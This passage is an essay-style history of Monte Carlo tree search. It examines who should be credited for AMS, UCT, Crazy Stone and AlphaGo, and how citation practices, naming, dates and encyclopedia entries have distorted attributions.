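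Coulom seems to have used the name "Monte Carlo tree search" for any method that combined tree search with Monte Carlo evaluation. He presented Crazy Stone's method as "a new algorithm for Monte-Carlo tree search" and an improvement on earlier ones, so he evidently did not think he was founding the field. Some planning researchers have since applied the name to Péret and Garcia's work.

Whether AMS was the first MCTS algorithm therefore depends partly on the definition. AMS counts as MCTS in Coulom's broad sense, but earlier methods such as sparse sampling might too. Under a narrower definition, an MCTS algorithm must grow a tree one simulation at a time and use the results so far to choose where to simulate next, which AMS does not do.

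### From UCT to AlphaGo

Chang and colleagues write in OR/MS Today that a core element of AlphaGo, MCTS with upper confidence bounds, "came from" their 2005 article on AMS. Fu was more cautious in his 2017 tutorial, *Markov Decision Processes, AlphaGo, and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, writing that the roots of MCTS "can be traced back" to AMS.

Their university, the University of Maryland, was less cautious. Its *Researchers write about Google's AlphaGo for OR/MS Today* (2016) calls the AMS article "a seminal influence on AlphaGo". A later university news item is headlined *AlphaGo family of AI programs grew from AMS simulation-based algorithms*.

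These statements hold only if AMS influenced UCT and UCT influenced AlphaGo. The second influence is well documented, because AlphaGo's search descends from programs such as MoGo, but the first is unproven. AlphaGo had also replaced UCB1 with a rule that uses a neural network's probabilities and has no logarithm. AlphaGo shares with AMS the general idea of an exploration bonus at every node, but not the procedure for sampling the tree, the exact bonus or the convergence proof.

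### Citation counts and separate fields

In September 2016, according to OR/MS Today, Google Scholar listed well over 2,000 citations for the two 2006 papers and 75 for the AMS article. Chang and colleagues say the main reason for the difference is that much of the AI community is unaware of advances in operations research.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone who followed the references in either 2006 paper could have found AMS. People who write a UCT program normally cite the UCT paper, whether or not they know what came before it, so the counts show which algorithm AI researchers used and discussed, not which came first.

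The lack of awareness was mutual. One member of the AMS group first heard of UCT at the 2012 workshop, almost six years after the UCT paper was published and four years after MoGo first beat a professional on the full board.

The two fields also publish differently. Operations researchers mostly value journal articles, which can take years to appear, as the AMS article did. Chang and colleagues say that conference papers count for little in promotions and that business schools may even hold them against a candidate. They add that the main INFORMS conferences publish no proceedings. AI researchers mostly publish at conferences with fixed deadlines. MoGo was using UCT in tournaments before UCT's inventors had presented it.

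Chang and colleagues complain that reviewers at AI conferences rarely check mathematical proofs closely. UCT is a good example, since Shah and colleagues did not explain the gap in its proof until 2019.

The fields also used different terms and notation. A program director at the National Science Foundation, which sponsored the workshop, thought this kept them from noticing that they were working on the same topics. "Adaptive multistage sampling" would not have suggested game trees to a Go programmer, and Chang and colleagues admit that the name Coulom chose captures the essence of the approach "far better".

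Similar barriers exist within AI. Vodopivec, Samothrakis and Šter (2017) write that most applied researchers in game AI still did not know of the connection between MCTS and reinforcement learning, which Silver had suggested in 2009. Differences between journals and conferences do not explain this well, since researchers in game AI and reinforcement learning both publish heavily at conferences.

### Confusing names

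Many people have used "UCT" to mean MCTS in general. The Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* page quotes the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who in 2010 described the state of the art in Go as "an UCT searcher with a small exploration constant". Gelly and Silver put "UCT" in the title of their 2007 paper on RAVE and "Monte-Carlo Tree Search" in the title of their 2011 article on the same work. By then "UCT" was misleading, because MoGo with RAVE played best with an exploration bonus of zero.

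This usage makes it easy to credit Kocsis and Szepesvári with the whole method, including the playouts. It can also hide disagreements about what mattered most. Pascutto thought the main breakthrough in Go was learning how to back up an uncertain Monte Carlo score. Coulom had also attributed his improvement over earlier algorithms mainly to his new backup method. But Crazy Stone later used plain averages instead, so that method was not essential to its success.

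The meaning of "rollout" has also changed. Kocsis and Szepesvári used "rollout-based planning" to mean a search built from complete simulated paths that start at the root. In the survey they later wrote with Gelly and colleagues, a rollout is only the part of the simulation beyond the stored tree. A reader who applies the later meaning to the 2006 paper could wrongly conclude that UCT always required random playouts.

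### Dates and versions

Many of the important papers have two dates, because their authors presented or circulated them well before the final version appeared:

| Work | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Abramson's expected-outcome model | 1987 | 1990 |
| Sparse sampling | 1999 | 2002 |
| AMS | 2002 | 2005 |
| Bouzy and Helmstetter's Go experiments | 2003 | 2004 |
| Bouzy's staged tree search | 2004 | 2006 |
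| Coulom's paper on Crazy Stone | May 2006 | 2007 |
| UCT | September 2006 | None |

The later dates place UCT a year before Coulom's paper, although Coulom presented his first. They also make Bouzy's staged search, which Coulom was trying to improve on, look as recent as UCT. Citations already differed in 2006, when Coulom dated Bouzy and Helmstetter's work to 2003 and Kocsis and Szepesvári dated it to 2004. Fu dates Coulom's presentation to "2005/2006".

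Coulom's paper also has two abstracts. The one in the copy on his website ends with Crazy Stone's victory in the tenth KGS tournament. The one in the French archive HAL, where he deposited *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* in November 2006, mentions the gold medal at the Computer Olympiad instead. The Olympiad took place around the time of the conference, so Coulom must have updated the abstract later. The 2007 proceedings still printed the older ending about the KGS tournament.

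Bibliographies also contain errors. In their survey, Gelly and colleagues, two of whom wrote the UCT paper, place it at the 15th European Conference on Machine Learning, but it was the 17th. They attribute Brügmann's report to the Max Planck Institute of Physics, other references attribute it to Syracuse University, and Coulom lists it as unpublished.

Wikipedia has spread several doubtful attributions. Its article on MCTS states twice that AMS was "the main seed for UCT", citing only the article by Chang and colleagues. Because the sentence does not name them, their opinion of their own work reads like an established fact. Wikipedia also calls AMS "probably convergent", where Chang and colleagues wrote "provably".

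The same encyclopedia article dates Brügmann's Go program to 1992 but lists his report under 1993. Brügmann may well have written the program before the report, but the article gives no evidence for the earlier year. The article also states that Galperin used Monte Carlo tree search for backgammon in 1994, but his program ran playouts after each legal move and did not build a tree.

Other references then rely on the encyclopedia. The Chessprogramming wiki cites it for the claim that most current MCTS programs use some variant of UCT, and Fu refers readers to it for the origin of the name MCTS. Agreement among such sources is therefore weak evidence, since they may depend on one another.

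### The 2017 award

Awards can also mislead readers about who invented what. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2017) gave its Test of Time Award to Gelly and Silver for *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, which they had presented there ten years earlier. Ukhanova explained in *Seminal Ideas from 2007* (2017), a post on Google's research blog, that the award recognised two additions to MCTS: quick estimates of moves during the search, which RAVE provides, and knowledge learned before the game. It did not credit Gelly and Silver with inventing MCTS or UCT.

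Gelly and Silver improved an existing program, MoGo, although Ukhanova also wrote that their work "ultimately led to" it. MoGo had been competing since July 2006, and the winning paper describes it as a program that used UCT and had already won KGS tournaments on three board sizes.

### Four common attributions, corrected

1. "Rémi Coulom invented Monte Carlo tree search." Coulom named it and, in Crazy Stone, showed that a Go program could grow its tree one playout at a time without permanently discarding moves. He did not invent playouts, and he regarded some earlier algorithms as Monte Carlo tree search too.

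2. "UCT repairs a flaw in Monte Carlo tree search." Chessprogramming wiki describes UCT in this way. The flaw it means is that a program may choose a losing move because random opponents rarely find the one reply that refutes it. This is a weakness of playouts without an adaptive tree. Crazy Stone was already addressing it by simulating strong replies more often, before the UCT paper appeared. UCT is a form of MCTS with a different selection rule, and it came with a proof, though an incomplete one, that it eventually finds the best move.

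3. "AlphaGo uses UCT." AlphaGo uses MCTS, but its selection rule is a variant of PUCT, in which a neural network's move probabilities scale the exploration bonus. The statement is true of MoGo in 2006.

4. "AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to train its two neural networks." Fu makes this claim, and it does not fit the program that beat Fan Hui, whose networks learned without search. The version that beat Lee Sedol learned to estimate values from games played with search. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero learned their move probabilities from the search as well.
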